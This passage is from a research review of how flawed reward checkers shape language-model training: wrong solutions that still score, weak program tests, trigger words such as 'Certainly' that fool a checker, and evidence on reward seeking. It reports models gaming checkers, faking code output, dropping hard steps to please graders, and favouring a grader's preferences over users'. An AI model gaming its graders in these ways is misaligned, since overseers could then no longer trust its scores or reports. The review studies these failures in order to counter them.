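Flawed solutions were most common on problems that the model rarely got right. Ding and colleagues concluded that flawed solutions help early in training, when the model has few sound ones to learn from, and hold it back later. When the researchers gave flawed solutions the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

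The final method gives +1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed one with the right answer and −1 to a wrong answer. Since GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, a reward of 0 encourages a flawed solution when that average is negative and discourages it when the average is positive.

| Eight attempts | Average reward | Effect on flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | Encouraged, because 0 is above average |
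| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.5 | Discouraged, because 0 is below average |

With Qwen2.5-32B, this raised the average score on six tests from 51.0 to 54.8. The share of correct answers whose reasoning was graded as flawed by Qwen3-32B fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%, perhaps because a model can guess the right option without a valid argument.

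Qwen3-32B had also labelled the data for the smaller model that detected flaws during training, so the trained model may partly have learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B labels as a flaw. People checked 20 correct answers from each model on each test, 120 in all. They found flaws in 15 of 60 answers before the change and 9 of 60 after it. This drop is consistent with Qwen3-32B's results but could be due to chance. The gain in test scores is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on Qwen3-32B's judgement.

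### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

A checker can miss a flaw in a program if it runs too few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this problem. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 other tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the original tests in some runs and the extra tests in others.

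In the runs with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all of them and confirmed that 1,342 (48%) were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. Treating every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs reported.

According to Zhang, these wrong programs received reward because the weak tests accepted errors the model was already making, not because training taught it to exploit the tests. The evidence for this is fairly good.

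- The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the start and end of training.
- Untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs.
- In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick.
- In two other small models, the problem didn't grow when Zhang doubled the length of training, though the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them.

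The weak tests made the model look better than it was by raising its reward on the training tasks by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, it was hardly worse than the model trained with the extra tests, which was ahead by 0.2 points, with an upper limit of 0.75 points.

Ding and colleagues gained more from penalising flawed solutions than Zhang did from better tests. The two studies don't conflict, because Ding's group used larger models, worked on mathematics and judged the steps as well as the answer. Zhang studied short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at finding and exploiting gaps in tests.

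### Why the pattern of checker errors matters

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with deliberate errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a certain format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm when the model could learn what triggered the mistake.

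In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with it, kept most of its correct reasoning and stopped improving too early. In another version, the word was "python", and the model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with an accurate checker.

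Whether training collapses or plateaus depends on how closely the rewarded habit is associated with correct answers. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the scores an accurate checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. Common habits with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average usually led to a plateau.

Lowering a checker's error rate didn't always improve training. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. When the researchers limited it to answers on one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because this pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

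Checkers in real use can have equally regular errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers of mathematics answers on numbers that were off by one. One checker allowed an error of 0.01%, so it rejected all of these numbers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. For example, it would accept 15,159 for 25,303 − 10,145, although the correct answer is 15,158. Its average error rate on these items was 16%, but a procedure that is always off by one would earn full reward on large numbers. Xin didn't train a model with this checker, so the effect on training is unknown.

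Gupta and Joshi also describe models that avoided the intended task. The models were asked to infer a logical rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. After training, one model listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding a rule.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can change the problems, the checker or both.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
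|---|---|---|
| More varied problems | Mostly the reward calculation above | May still leave out the items that matter |
| Grading the steps | Ding and colleagues: average score rose from 51.0 to 54.8 | The model can learn to please the grader |
| Stronger hidden tests | Zhang: removed 8.4 points of inflated reward | Little gain in ability in small models |
| Training on exposing items | BERT reached almost 100% on HANS after training on similar items | May fix only familiar kinds of item |

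**Grading steps** is the only one of these remedies that can penalise a flawed procedure on an item where it gives the right answer, but the results depend on how the steps are scored. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the model left out uncertain steps and stopped improving. In another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, rewording a model's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a step grader. Graders also miss some flawed reasoning, and a model's written steps may not show the procedure it used.

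**Stronger tests** don't depend on what the model writes about its reasoning. They should be hidden from the model, which could otherwise write a program that handles only the tested inputs. A developer can find the weakest tests before training with little computation. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed extra tests. This share predicted which tasks would later reward programs that fail the extra tests (rank correlation 0.80), and repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the problem. New tests also need checking. In one audit described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 62% of the repair tests written by language models rejected a correct solution.

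**Using an accurate checker occasionally** takes fewer resources than using it throughout, and gives some idea of what rare exposing items might do. Egashira and colleagues switched to an accurate checker once every ten steps. This mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early, but preventing a collapse required an accurate check every second step. In most cases the bad habit remained, because a model could write "Certainly" and still get the sum right. A flawed procedure gives wrong answers on exposing items, so these items should discourage it more strongly. The model could still learn to use the correct procedure only on items that look like the exposing ones.

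### What to keep out of training

Suppose a model changes a zero to a nine when borrowing but takes nothing from the next column to the left, so it answers 458 to 503 − 145. The developer then trains it on thousands of three-digit problems that require borrowing across a zero. The model might learn the general rule of moving left until it finds a digit it can reduce, or it might learn to take one from the next column unless that column is also zero. Both rules give the correct answer, 358, for 503 − 145. On 5003 − 1457, the second rule gives 3646 instead of 3546, the same wrong answer the model would have given before the added training.

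The developer can tell these outcomes apart by leaving entire types of items out of training. The error rates below are invented to show what to look for.

| Item | In training? | Errors before | Errors after, flaw removed | Errors after, only symptoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 503 − 145 | Yes | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 5003 − 1457 | No | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 503 − 145 as a refund in an email | No | 30% | 1% | 20% |
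| 507 − 203 | No | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The last item is a control that contains a zero but needs no borrowing, and its correct answer is 304. A model that has learned to take one from the hundreds whenever the tens digit is zero will answer 204, in which case the training has replaced one flaw with another.

The developer has to hold out problems that differ from the rest in a way that matters to the suspected rule, such as the number of zeros, the length of the numbers or the setting. Holding out a random tenth of the training problems wouldn't work, because those would be like 503 − 145 too.

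Developers also have to keep some held-out items out of their decisions about the model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which still use the flawed procedure on 5% of exposing items, and tests each on the same 20 items. Each version has a 36% chance of a perfect score, so at least one will almost certainly get it. If the developer releases that version because of its score, the score is not evidence that the flaw is gone. Testing the chosen version once, on a separate held-out set, avoids this problem.

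### Varied training and seeking reward

Varied training makes it harder for a narrow flawed procedure to persist, because a rule that works on one kind of problem gets no reward on the others. But working out what the grader will accept is useful in many settings, as correct subtraction is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in training by reward. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

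*Physics of RL*, an essay, uses a simple model of the same idea to show how this could happen. In each attempt, the simulated AI either reasons about the reward or tackles the task directly. Both approaches improve with use, and the improvement partly carries over to similar environments. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do, it comes to dominate once there are enough environments, even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is initially, the more environments this takes.

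The result depends heavily on those assumptions. The essay calls some of them unrealistic, including that getting better at the task directly doesn't help when the AI reasons about reward. Readers objected that the model leaves out any disadvantage of reasoning about reward, and that ordinary skills such as arithmetic also work across many environments. Variety in environments could therefore favour the correct procedure just as well.

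A model that seeks reward can still give correct answers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that considers writing a program to fit only the tests, but expects a grader to notice and so solves the task properly. Such a model could pass every item meant to expose a flawed procedure, as long as it expected someone to check the answer.

A separating item for this case needs a grader and a user with different preferences. Apollo Research and OpenAI created that situation by training versions of a model on documents that described the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users. Versions with more reward training favored the grader's preferences more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The results may differ because the models or their training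 differ, so it remains unclear how often reward training has this effect.
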